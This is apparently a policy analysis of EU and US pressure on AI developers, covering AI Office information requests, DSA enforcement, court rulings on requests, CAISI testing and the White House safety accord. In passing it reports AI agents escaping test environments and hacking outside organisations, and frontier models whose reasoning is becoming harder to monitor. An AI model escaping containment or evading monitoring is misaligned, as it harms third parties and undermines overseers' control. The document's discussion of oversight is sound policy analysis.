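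### Follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into the systems of outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported the requests on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The same day, the Commission's scientific panel, 60 outside experts who advise the AI Office, held a special meeting on loss of control and on whether people can still monitor advanced models, according to the European Commission.

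In November, Uuk described a Commission request to the two companies for additional information. This may have been a second round of questions or a fuller version of the October ones. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

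The legal basis for these requests is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes before release. Virkkunen maintained that the existing rules were adequate for such cases, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), but some lawyers doubt it. One possible answer, which people familiar with the matter gave to Bloomberg, is that a company can fail in its duty to assess risks even during internal research.

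Before it could fine either company for the incidents, the Commission would have to establish that the Act applies to them, probably in court. It could ask questions without doing this first, and both companies replied. Either could have argued that questions about exempt research were not necessary for assessing compliance, but refusing to answer would have looked terrible after a security breach. The companies may have answered more to protect their reputations than to avoid a penalty.

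By 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far. Four months after its new powers began, the Commission had not publicly gone beyond the second measure with either company.

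### Did companies outside the Code get more questions?

The public evidence shows questions following silence and incidents. It doesn't show them following a refusal to sign the Code.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, and both received follow-up questions. OpenAI received a formal request in October even though it had volunteered access to a model in May. Meta is the best-known company that has not signed. Borak lists its models, along with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, among those involved in the hacking incidents that preceded the August requests. Yet the reports of October and November name only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the follow-up questions. Meta may have received questions that nobody reported, or its incident may have been less serious. Still, if refusing to sign reliably brought heavier scrutiny, one would expect to see it in Meta's case.

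More than 30 companies received the copyright questions, while the Commission's list of full signatories to the Code had 28 names in April and 21 by September. At least three recipients must therefore have been outside the Code, and at least ten if the shorter list already applied in August. These counts are weak evidence about unequal treatment, because many more companies are outside the Code than inside it. Also, an outsider that had published its training-data summary and answered informal questions would apparently have received no letter on copyright.

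Signing could still reduce the formal questions a developer receives, even if officials don't consider who has signed. Signatories meet the AI Office regularly in their task force, so they have more chances to build the "very close dialogue" that spared some developers in August. A developer that hasn't signed could get the same benefit by talking to the Office just as often, in which case signing would make little difference.

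The Commission could settle most of this by publishing how many requests it sent to signatories and how many to others, without naming anyone. Until it does, developers can't see the difference in scrutiny, so it is unlikely to influence them.

### Little sign yet of changed conduct

By early December 2026, neither the answers to the August requests nor a summary of them was public, and no known change in a developer's safety practice could be traced to the requests. Fifteen weeks is a short time for a change to appear, so the lack of a known change is weak evidence that the requests had no effect.

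The copyright requests will be the easiest to judge because anyone can check whether a company has published its training-data summary. Someone could list the developers that had no summary on 24 August and check again a year later. If most had published one by then, the requests would be a plausible cause, especially if companies that received no letter still had not. But this would show only that requests can get companies to publish a document, and even a thin summary would pass the simplest version of the test.

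The effect of the safety requests will be much harder to judge. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their practices after the incidents, and both presumably had changes to describe. But a company whose agent has just broken into someone else's computers has strong reasons to tighten its test environments even without a request. The requests could matter if they led a company to do something it had not planned, or to keep a precaution it would have dropped once the news coverage faded. Only internal records, or an evaluation under Article 92, would show whether that happened.

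The burden of answering is too small to change a large developer's conduct, but the written answers might. A developer that tells the Commission it monitors its test environments risks a fine if that is false, which gives it a new reason to monitor them.

### Too few people to check the answers

The AI Office had more than 140 staff, about 40 of whom worked on AI safety. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) presented the 38 extra posts as an expansion already under way, but they depended on the 2027 budget, so they may not have been filled when the first answers arrived.

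For the copyright questions, these numbers are manageable. Thirty-odd replies is about one for each of the Office's 34 regulation and compliance staff, and checking whether a company has published a summary is quick. The safety answers are harder to check. Only a few developers received those questions, but an official can't verify a claim about protection against model theft by reading it. Someone who knows how the attack would work has to test the defence. The same small unit also has to run the compliance dialogues, follow up incidents and prepare evaluations.

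Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all 38 new posts went to the safety unit, it would have about 80. The scientific panel adds expertise, but most of its members have academic jobs and can't replace full-time inspectors. The Office has also opened channels through which whistleblowers and companies that build on a model can report problems. These reports help the Office learn where to look without much work, although they add to the material someone has to read.

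Pour Demain is also one of the groups behind the open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes, along with The Future Society, the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with every measure the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the Commission to be able to check developers' reports of their computing power use and their own test results.

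The groups' case for verification is stronger than their case for escalating to fines. The Commission can't know whether a fine or a withdrawal is justified until it has checked the answers, and a penalty based on unverified paperwork would be easy to attack in court. But the groups are right that questions become less effective if bad answers never have consequences, because a developer that learns this will treat each new request as routine paperwork.

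*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that verification would still leave a gap. The Code lets developers decide much of what counts as an adequate test or an acceptable risk, so the Office would often be checking a company against its own standard. One example is GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported in its published safety document for the model that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but released it anyway, relying mainly on its underlying alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as intended. The Commission could confirm every fact in that document and still have no agreed standard for whether the release was acceptable. The paper proposes that the AI Office list the points in a model's development where developers make such judgements, publish that list, and have developers explain their choice at each point. This would make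 the answers easier to compare across companies, but also longer.

The AI Office has begun to prepare for closer inspection. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the frontier laboratories. An official at a developer's office could check a claim on the spot instead of sending another letter, but the Commission would first have to find enough qualified people.

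## EU information requests to online platforms

By December 2026 the AI Office had been sending formal information requests to AI developers for less than four months. The European Commission has sent such requests to online platforms since October 2023 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on illegal content, advertising and public risks on large online services. That is long enough to see which requests led to a change and which were only followed by more requests. The DSA record shows how large companies respond to requests when they would rather carry on as before. It doesn't show whether friction gets firms to join a regime, because no platform above the size threshold can stay out of the DSA.

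### From a question to a fine

The DSA imposes its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess the risks they create for society, keep a searchable public archive of their advertisements, and give qualified researchers access to their public data. The European Commission supervises them itself. Its *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* (very large online platforms and search engines) has included ChatGPT since 31 August 2026. The duties start four months after the Commission notifies a provider, so OpenAI should have to comply from around the new year.

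*European Commission initiates procedures under the DSA* (Radel-Cormann, 2024) explains that Article 67 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets the Commission request information to assess whether a service complies. As in competition cases, a platform can leave a "simple request" unanswered but can be fined for a misleading answer. The DSA caps this fine at 1 per cent of annual turnover. A request "by decision" is binding, though the platform can ask the EU courts to annul the decision. A platform that ignores a binding request risks the same fine, plus a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover.

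If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings without first sending a request. In May 2025 it opened proceedings against the pornography site XNXX, to which it had sent no publicly known request. Once proceedings are open, the Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases, such as the suspension of a feature, while it investigates. It can accept commitments from the platform and make them legally binding, or send preliminary findings and later decide that the platform has broken the Act. The fine for a breach can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

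### About half the recipients ended up in proceedings

The European Commission's list, updated on 6 November 2026, has 76 entries for information requests to 23 services, counting Facebook and Instagram separately. More than a fifth of the entries come from a single round of requests to 17 services, which the Commission announced in *Commission sends requests for information to 17 Very Large Online Platforms* (2024).

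The Commission later opened proceedings against 12 of the 23. It has fined three of them: X (€120 million in December 2025), Temu (€200 million in May 2026) and AliExpress (€550 million in July 2026). TikTok has given binding commitments twice and AliExpress once, in June 2025, but the Commission still fined AliExpress a year later.

The number of requests a platform receives is a poor guide to whether the Commission will open proceedings against it. Google's five services have received 13 requests in total, and none has faced proceedings. Temu received two, and the Commission opened proceedings four months after the first. It opened proceedings against X 67 days after the first request, and against Booking.com after 33 months. A platform therefore can't tell from a request alone whether it will face proceedings.

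The real number of requests is higher than 76. The list shows three simple requests to X and one by decision, but the full text of the ruling against X, the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), records six simple requests. The full text became public only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, notes that the Commission presumes the evidence it collects, including requests, to be confidential.

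The secrecy makes it easy to underestimate the effect of requests. If a platform notices a fault while drafting its answer and fixes it, the public may never find out. Several of the 11 services that received requests but faced no proceedings may have made such fixes, or hardly any may have. The Commission's list records a change for only one of them, LinkedIn.

### LinkedIn gives up an advertising tool

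Microsoft's LinkedIn used to let advertisers target people by the LinkedIn groups they had joined. Civil liberties organisations complained to the Commission in February 2024, and the Commission asked LinkedIn about the tool in March, according to Silicon UK's *LinkedIn Disables Ad Feature In Europe Over Targeting Concerns*. The organisations complained that advertisers could use group membership to single people out by ethnic origin, political opinions or other sensitive traits, which the DSA forbids.

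The Commission's list dates the request to 14 March. On 7 June, 85 days later, the Commission welcomed LinkedIn's announcement that it had fully disabled the tool in the EU (statement reproduced in IEU Monitoring, 2024). LinkedIn didn't admit a breach. Its vice-president for legal and digital safety, Patrick Corrigan, said the company made the change "to prevent any misconception" about how advertisers could use the tool, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn discontinues group-based ad targeting to comply with DSA*.

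LinkedIn had little to lose by giving way, since it dropped only one way of choosing an audience, in one region, and could still sell advertisements there. The March request probably worked as a warning. It showed that the Commission had a specific suspicion, and to defend the tool LinkedIn would have had to explain in writing how it kept sensitive data out of its advertising, with a fine for a misleading answer. The amount of paperwork can hardly have decided the outcome, because the list shows only two requests to LinkedIn, one of which was the mailing to 17 services. The complainants deserve much of the credit because they gave the Commission a precise question to ask.

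### TikTok Lite and the threat of suspension

TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the TikTok app, had a rewards programme that gave users points for tasks such as watching videos. The Commission feared that the programme was addictive and sent TikTok a request for information on 17 April 2024. Five days later it opened proceedings and sent a second request, this time by decision. It also announced that it intended to suspend the programme as an interim measure. TikTok had itself suspended the programme by 24 April.

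Accounts of the suspension differ. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU* calls it voluntary, while Fortune's *ByteDance agrees to withdraw its addictive TikTok Lite app for teens* (2024) reports that the investigation forced it. TikTok acted before the Commission had ordered anything, but an order was clearly coming.

On 5 August the Commission made two commitments by TikTok binding. TikTok promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024) and not to launch another programme that would get round the withdrawal (EEAS, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*). TikTok did not concede a breach (Silicon UK, *TikTok Withdraws Rewards Programme From EU After DSA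 Probe*). But relaunching the programme would now breach the commitments, so the Commission would no longer have to prove that such a programme is addictive.

The threat of interim measures was the main reason TikTok stopped the programme. TikTok kept it running after the first request and stopped within two days of the announcement about interim measures. The five days between the request and the announcement are too short to prove that the request alone would have failed, but the difference in speed is hard to explain otherwise. Resisting would also have gained TikTok little, since it stood to lose the programme for the length of the investigation anyway.

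The Commission has had much less success with TikTok's main app. It opened proceedings in February and December 2024 and was still issuing preliminary findings in November 2026. A company can give up a new, separate feature far more easily than the product that earns its money. If the same holds for AI, the Commission's power to keep a model off the market will give it the most leverage before or just after a release, when few customers depend on the model.

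### X answers the questions and keeps its practices

The social network X missed the deadline of 28 August 2023 for its first risk assessment report under the DSA, so the Commission sent it a letter on 5 September with questions about elections and public debate. X delivered the report nine days later, so it was evidently able to produce one when asked.

The Commission sent X its first formal request on 12 October 2023, asking about ten provisions of the Act. By June 2025 it had sent six simple requests. X refused none of them and answered in 14 letters. Its answer to the fourth took five letters over nearly seven weeks. Officials also met the company's representatives four times in early 2024.

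The Commission's complaints concerned three practices:

- X sold its blue "verified" checkmark to subscribers without properly checking who they were.
- Its archive of advertisements was hard to search.
- It kept out researchers who were entitled to its public data.

According to Fabbri, the archive made users wait 3 minutes and 20 seconds for each report, even an empty one, and a French research institute found that it held only 58 per cent of the advertisements shown to a sample of users.

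The requests may have had some effect on researchers' access to X's data. The first request asked about this access in October 2023, and by November X had introduced an application form. X approved no applicants before 26 January 2024, the day it sent its first answers to the second request. The timing could be a coincidence. Even with the form in place, X had rejected 95.8 per cent of applications as of May 2024.

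X had more at stake than LinkedIn or TikTok. The checkmark came with a paid subscription, and free access for researchers would have undercut a data service that cost up to $5,000. The 14 letters were a small burden by comparison, and X seems to have treated them as a normal part of doing business. Chan reported in *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* that any penalty risked a dispute between Brussels and Washington over free speech, which may also have encouraged X to take this approach.

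The requests still gave the Commission useful evidence. The decision of December 2025 cites X's answers widely, although the Commission also relied on interviews, independent studies and its own tests of the site. X argued that the law was new, its wording vague and the Commission's guidance lacking. The Commission answered that accepting this argument would in effect delay the Act. It fined X €120 million almost 26 months after the first request. It also addressed the decision to Musk personally and to X.AI Holdings, then the parent of the AI developer xAI. In February 2026 X and Musk went to court to overturn the fine, according to The Record's *Musk and X launch legal appeal against EU's record €120 million fine*.

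X agreed to change two of the three practices only after the fine. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the plan, which was accepted in July 2026. X will make its advertisement archive easier to search, give eligible researchers free data, and stop forbidding them to collect public data automatically. X has six months to carry out the plan, and an independent audit will follow, so the results will not be known before 2027.

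The Commission accepted X's plan even though the Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had found its audit measures inadequate and the plan as a whole insufficient. In response, the Commission clarified several points that X must follow. It may have accepted a weak plan from a company that is suing it out of political caution, or because it judged that some access in 2027 is better than none. The audit should make it easier to tell which explanation is right.

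In March 2024 the Commission asked X how it was handling the risks of content made by generative AI, and X replied in two letters that April. The letters didn't settle the Commission's concerns, and in January 2026 it opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into X.

Three firms are too few to separate the effect of the threat's strength from the effect of how much each firm stood to lose by changing, so these episodes don't establish that threats work and questions don't. LinkedIn faced the mildest pressure but also had the least to give up, while X faced a long investigation and had revenue to protect. The X case does show that a steady run of questions alone will not necessarily move a large company that has decided to resist.

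### How heavy a request may be

EU courts have dealt with burdensome information requests mainly in competition cases, where the Commission has had a similar power for much longer. They will probably apply the same principles under the DSA, including to whether the Commission could have sent X sixty requests instead of six. The Commission itself relied on competition case law by analogy when it set the fine in its decision on X.

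In the first important case, the Commission was investigating a suspected cement cartel and sent the German company HeidelbergCement 11 groups of questions running to about 94 pages, according to Competition Policy International (2016). HeidelbergCement and three other producers went to court. Lexgo's *The Court of Justice of the EU annuls the Commission decisions* recounts that they complained about the volume of information requested and the poor explanation, and that the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, dismissed their actions.

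In March 2016, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, annulled the Commission's decisions on appeal in *HeidelbergCement v Commission* and its companion rulings. Wolters Kluwer's *Limits on EU information requests in competition investigations* quotes the central finding that the Commission's reasons were "excessively succinct, vague and generic". Like a request under the AI Act, a binding competition request must state its purpose and the firm's right to go to court.

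The duty to give reasons protects firms against pointless questions. Unless the Commission identifies the suspected infringement, a firm can't judge whether the information is necessary, as Steptoe's *The CoJ's Judgments in the Cement Case* explains. The courts can't judge it either. According to Mondaq's *Court of Justice invalidates European Commission request for information in cartel investigation*, how much detail the Commission owes depends partly on the stage of the case. In the cement case, the Commission already knew enough to be more precise. A regulator that keeps sending questions to the same firm should therefore expect to explain its requests more precisely each time.

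The cement ruling does not limit the length of a request, however, and the same 94 pages might well have been upheld with a clear explanation. Clifford Chance's *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's Cement judgments* (2016) predicted that the rulings would restrain simple requests as well. This is plausible because a firm can decline a vague simple request more confidently if the binding decision that would follow is likely to fail in court.

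Meta's case was more directly about volume. In 2020 the Commission ordered it to hand over every document containing certain phrases that three of its managers had handled, and threatened a daily fine of €8 million. The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission* (2023) lists "big question", "for free" and "shut down" among the phrases, which would probably catch many irrelevant emails. Meta said it had handed over more than a million documents since 2019, according to the Irish Examiner's *EU court rejects Meta challenge against EU antitrust requests for information*.

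Meta argued that a search certain to capture so much irrelevant material could not be necessary. The General Court rejected this in May 2023, in case T-451/20. The test, according to slides from the Italian university Unimore (2026), is whether the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it made the request, that the information might help it determine whether the suspected infringement had occurred. The court also declined to assess necessity for the request as a whole. Meta challenged that refusal in its appeal, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-496/23 P* (2024). If the approach stands, a company can't win by objecting to the volume of material requested and has to show what is wrong with particular search terms.

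In February 2026 Athanasios Rantos, an Advocate General who gives the Court of Justice independent advice, recommended dismissing Meta's appeals. He reasoned that necessity and proportionality can't depend on purely quantitative criteria, and that the Commission need not show in advance that each document is relevant (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms*, 2026). His opinion doesn't bind the judges, but they usually follow such advice (Foo, *EU court adviser rejects Meta's fight against EU antitrust demands for Facebook*, 2026).

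### Requests meant mainly as a burden

Necessity requires a plausible link between the information and something the Commission is entitled to investigate. Proportionality requires that the burden not be excessive for that purpose, a test Qualcomm invoked without success. Together, these tests allow the Commission to make very burdensome requests as long as it has a real question to investigate.

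A regulator that sent requests mainly to make staying out of a voluntary code unpleasant would struggle to meet the first test. Refusing to sign isn't an infringement, so it can't be the suspected infringement behind a request. EU law also lets courts annul an act for "misuse of powers", which means using a power for a purpose other than the one it was granted for. An email from an official saying that a developer needed "more paperwork until it signs" would be strong evidence of such misuse.

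Without such an email, the motive would be hard to prove. Officials can want a developer to sign and also want to know how it protects its models from theft. If the question about theft is relevant and they explain it properly, wanting the signature probably won't make the request unlawful. The limits may be even looser outside competition law, because supervisors under the DSA and the AI Act ask whether a company is complying and don't always need to suspect a particular breach first. The courts have not yet settled how far that difference goes.

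Court action is also slow. An appeal to the Court of Justice doesn't normally suspend the ruling it challenges, so a company may have to answer a request years before it learns whether the request was lawful. Meta's dispute over the 2020 orders was still awaiting the Advocate General's opinion nearly six years later. Meta did gain a concession early on, when it asked for interim protection and the Commission agreed to have the most sensitive personal documents examined in a virtual data room with restricted access.

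## US federal pressure to join voluntary model testing and safety commitments

By June 2026, every major US AI developer except Meta had agreed to let the federal government test its most capable models, although no statute required it. US officials have asked developers to volunteer and so have mostly avoided the kind of dispute that can arise in the European Union, where a company can ask a court to decide whether officials had good reason to send it a burdensome request. It is harder to work out why developers joined in the United States than in Europe, because US officials have not published a warning that firms outside the arrangement will face more scrutiny.

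### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs the tests. An executive order from President Biden had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. On 2 June 2026, he signed an order that brought back government review before release but made it voluntary, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

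OpenAI and Anthropic had been working with the government on such tests for some time when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. The new agreements cover evaluations before release and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and Trump's AI Action Plan.

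CAISI can test a model before and after its release. Developers may also give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains. These versions are useful because testers learn little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon if it refuses to answer. The tests take place in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026), so the testers can presumably use secret information about threats that a company would not have.

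The June order added a waiting period by inviting developers to offer a "covered frontier model" to the government for up to 30 days before they give it to trusted partners, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Because the review is voluntary, a developer that disliked the findings could presumably release the model anyway.

In Europe, the Commission has warned companies outside the Code of Practice to expect more friction. In the US arrangement, the friction falls on companies that join, since only they may have to wait up to 30 days and hand over models with the safeguards off. For the invented product that earns €1 billion a year, a 30-day delay would defer about €82 million in revenue, or about €9 million in profit at Anthropic's margin. The true cost is probably lower, since a developer can do other launch work during the wait, but it likely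 still exceeds the cost of answering a few questionnaires.

In the joining rule, the wait increases *C*, the cost of joining, and *S*, the friction avoided, looks close to zero, so developers must have joined mostly for other reasons. They may have wanted the tests themselves, because a company about to release a model with dangerous abilities has reason to want a second opinion from people with security clearances. If that was the main reason, officials didn't need to apply much pressure.

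### Meta, the last holdout

Officials urged Meta by email to submit its models, according to a New York Times report that Stanciuc relays. Meta had not publicly confirmed what the emails said. *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) described tense negotiations between the company's policy team and the Commerce Department. A deal may have been close even then, since the headline of Hale (2026) on 24 June was the quotation *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. Meta therefore probably objected to particular terms rather than to testing itself, whereas in Europe it had refused the Code outright.

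A few emails and difficult meetings are a trivial burden for a company as large as Meta, so if they worked, it was because of what Meta thought might follow. The Commerce Department, which was asking for the models, also administers most US export controls, and Anthropic was fighting one of those controls that same month, according to Fortune. Unlike a questionnaire, an export control can cut off a developer's foreign customers overnight.

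The Anthropic episode is poor evidence that refusing to test was dangerous, though. Anthropic was already cooperating with the government on testing, so the control was very unlikely to have been a punishment for staying out. Meta could have learned from the episode that the government was willing to use its power over AI developers, or equally that cooperation offered little protection.

By early August Meta was reportedly taking part in the White House's voluntary testing framework, alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. That suggests it had stopped holding out, though joining the framework may not be the same as signing an agreement with CAISI. Meta's reasons are unclear. The emails may have persuaded it, or it may have got the terms it wanted. Meta also disclosed its own testing incident around this time, which would have made it awkward to remain the only major US developer refusing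 outside tests.

### The White House accord

After the summer's hacking incidents, four of which Anthropic reported, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It takes its name from Trump's preferred term for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four things that each company should have:

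- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they behave, during training and after release, including whether they hack into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who also checks the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees this work and receives the auditors' reports.

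The accord at first had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some on 3 December with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies were more cautious about the board committee. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that they "will aim" to convene it by the same day.

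These deadlines are easy to meet. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything. The standards due in January are internal, and the companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards and best practices. An auditor may therefore end up checking a company against the company's own rules, much as the AI Office may have to do under the EU Code.

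It's also unclear how much the companies will have to change, because many leading developers already did much of what the text calls for, as with the EU Code. The board committee may be the most useful addition, because directors warned in writing by an auditor can't easily claim they didn't know about a problem. That could matter at OpenAI, where executives dismissed internal safety concerns months before any of its models had broken into someone else's systems, according to a New York Times report cited by Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

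### What happens to a firm that falls short

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that misses a deadline breaks a promise to the president but no law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, referred to "consequences" for companies that fall short. Gold and Talcott (2026) noted in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that the pact still raised questions about enforcement. Semafor still described the accord as "nonbinding" two months later, when the companies agreed their deadlines (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

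One possible consequence of breaking the commitments is a binding law. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. But a new law would presumably apply to every frontier developer, including those that had kept their promises, so the threat gives each company only a weak reason to keep its own. A company might cut corners and hope that the others would do enough to keep Congress from legislating.

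The task force is poorly placed to supply the missing threat, because its job includes preventing "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026) and it agreed the deadlines with the companies that have to meet them. It can learn something about the risks. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). But the task force has only 120 days, until about 12 February 2027. If nobody extends that period, it will have less than two weeks after the January deadline to find out which companies met it.

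Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A permanent board with its own staff could at least keep asking questions after February.

### Friction and the other reasons to join

A developer might also join to protect its federal contracts. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, August 2026) described technology companies pitching safety ideas to keep those contracts. This could help explain why Meta was the last to agree to testing. Meta earns nearly all of its money from advertising, so it has less reason to please the government than Microsoft and Google, which sell a great deal of software and computing to government agencies. But Meta is only one case, and it could have held out for an unrelated reason, such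 as a dispute over how CAISI would protect its code.

Nvidia probably signed the accord for a different reason. It mainly designs chips, and it needs US export licences to sell its most advanced ones in some countries, so it would have had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the administration even without the threat of an inspection.

The president can also do companies favours unrelated to safety. On the day of the signing, Trump repeated his support for rapidly building more data centres, which every signatory wants and many communities oppose. Personal relationships matter too. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for the company, gave $25 million with his wife in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. A company that has invested in Trump's goodwill has more to lose by embarrassing him, though the donation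 doesn't show that OpenAI signed to please him or that he would go easy on it.

Both sides also had reason to avoid stricter rules. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and some states had already passed their own reporting laws for AI developers. A voluntary accord let the companies show that they were acting, at a much lower cost than federal licensing, and let Trump tell voters the same thing.

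Administrative friction looks minor compared with these reasons. The clearest example is the series of emails and meetings with Meta, and even those may have mattered mainly as a reminder of the government's other powers. Friction would be the most likely cause if a developer with no federal contracts, no exports to protect and no interest in the president's goodwill joined after months of official questions. None of the companies here comes close to fitting that description.

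### The FTC asks questions but offers no way out

The Federal Trade Commission has imposed far more friction on AI developers than CAISI or the task force. In October 2026 it demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and then testimony from Anthropic's executives. Lawyers can handle most of a document request, but executives have to prepare for and give testimony themselves.

Both companies were already cooperating with CAISI on testing and had signed the White House accord, but they still came under federal scrutiny within weeks. As far as is publicly known, the FTC has not offered to ask fewer questions of companies that make particular commitments. Because joining these arrangements does not reduce scrutiny, the investigation gives other developers no reason to join. They may even conclude that disclosing an incident attracts investigators, since the demands covered security incidents,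 among other subjects.

The FTC could still change how the companies behave. Anthropic warned that the investigation could lead to design changes as well as costs. The design changes matter more, because the largest developers can easily pay the costs, while a redesign would change their conduct. But a company pitching its shares to investors has good reason to list every risk it can think of, so the warning is weak evidence that any redesign was under way. It also doesn't show whether a redesign would make the models safer or only easier to defend in a consumer protection case.

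The FTC may also offer the best way to hold a company to the accord. The agency has often treated a broken public promise, such as one in a privacy policy, as a deceptive practice. If a developer told customers that an independent auditor had checked its safety controls, and no auditor had, the FTC could try to bring a similar case. It would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them, which would be easier with a specific statement about an audit than with the accord's general language. Nobody has tested this argument on the accord. If it succeeded, it would give developers a reason to avoid making safety promises, because failing to do something is not deceptive if the company never promised to do it.

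Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in January 2025, is also a vice chair of the task force. Nothing public ties the FTC's demands to the accord, but a developer thinking of dropping out might wonder whether they are linked. An official could create a useful incentive by making the link explicit, for example by promising that the FTC would take an honest outside audit into account before demanding documents. Companies that only heard rumours of a link would be frightened but wouldn't know what they had to do.

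### Pressure that courts and Congress can't easily check

Critics of informal pressure object that it lets officials get around the bodies that normally restrain them. A company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow a formal demand, and the agency needs a court order to enforce one. But if the company gets an unwelcome email from the Commerce Department, it has no formal decision to challenge, and if it gives in, officials never have to show that the pressure was lawful. Officials can also treat companies they dislike more strictly than their friends, and outsiders have no published standard for judging the difference.

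The secrecy of the testing framework makes this objection stronger. The White House finalised it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Members of Congress had already attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". The accord is public, but a Newsweek commentary, as summarised by Newsroom America, argued that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI. Informal arrangements are also easy to reverse. Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement with a signature, and his successor could drop the testing framework just as quickly.

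Defenders of the approach can reply that it was fast. When models were escaping from their test environments in the summer of 2026, CAISI already had agreements with most of the companies involved, while no comparable federal law was in force. Defenders can also point out that nobody forced the companies to sign and that Congress can still act. Johnson promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel". Some of the secrecy is also sensible, because a published account of how a model helped testers design a weapon would help other people design one.

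That last argument justifies keeping test results secret, but it is a much weaker reason to hide the rules, such as which models the framework covers and what a developer gets in return for taking part. The point about consent is also weaker than it looks, because a company may "volunteer" for fear of losing a contract or an export licence. US courts can step in when an agency turns such pressure into a general policy. A federal appeals court did so in 1999 with a workplace safety programme that used the threat of inspections to get employers to join. Pressure applied through scattered emails is much harder to challenge in court. Publishing the framework and every signed agreement, with sensitive technical details removed, would meet much of the objection without slowing the tests.

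### Sacks and Amodei on regulatory capture

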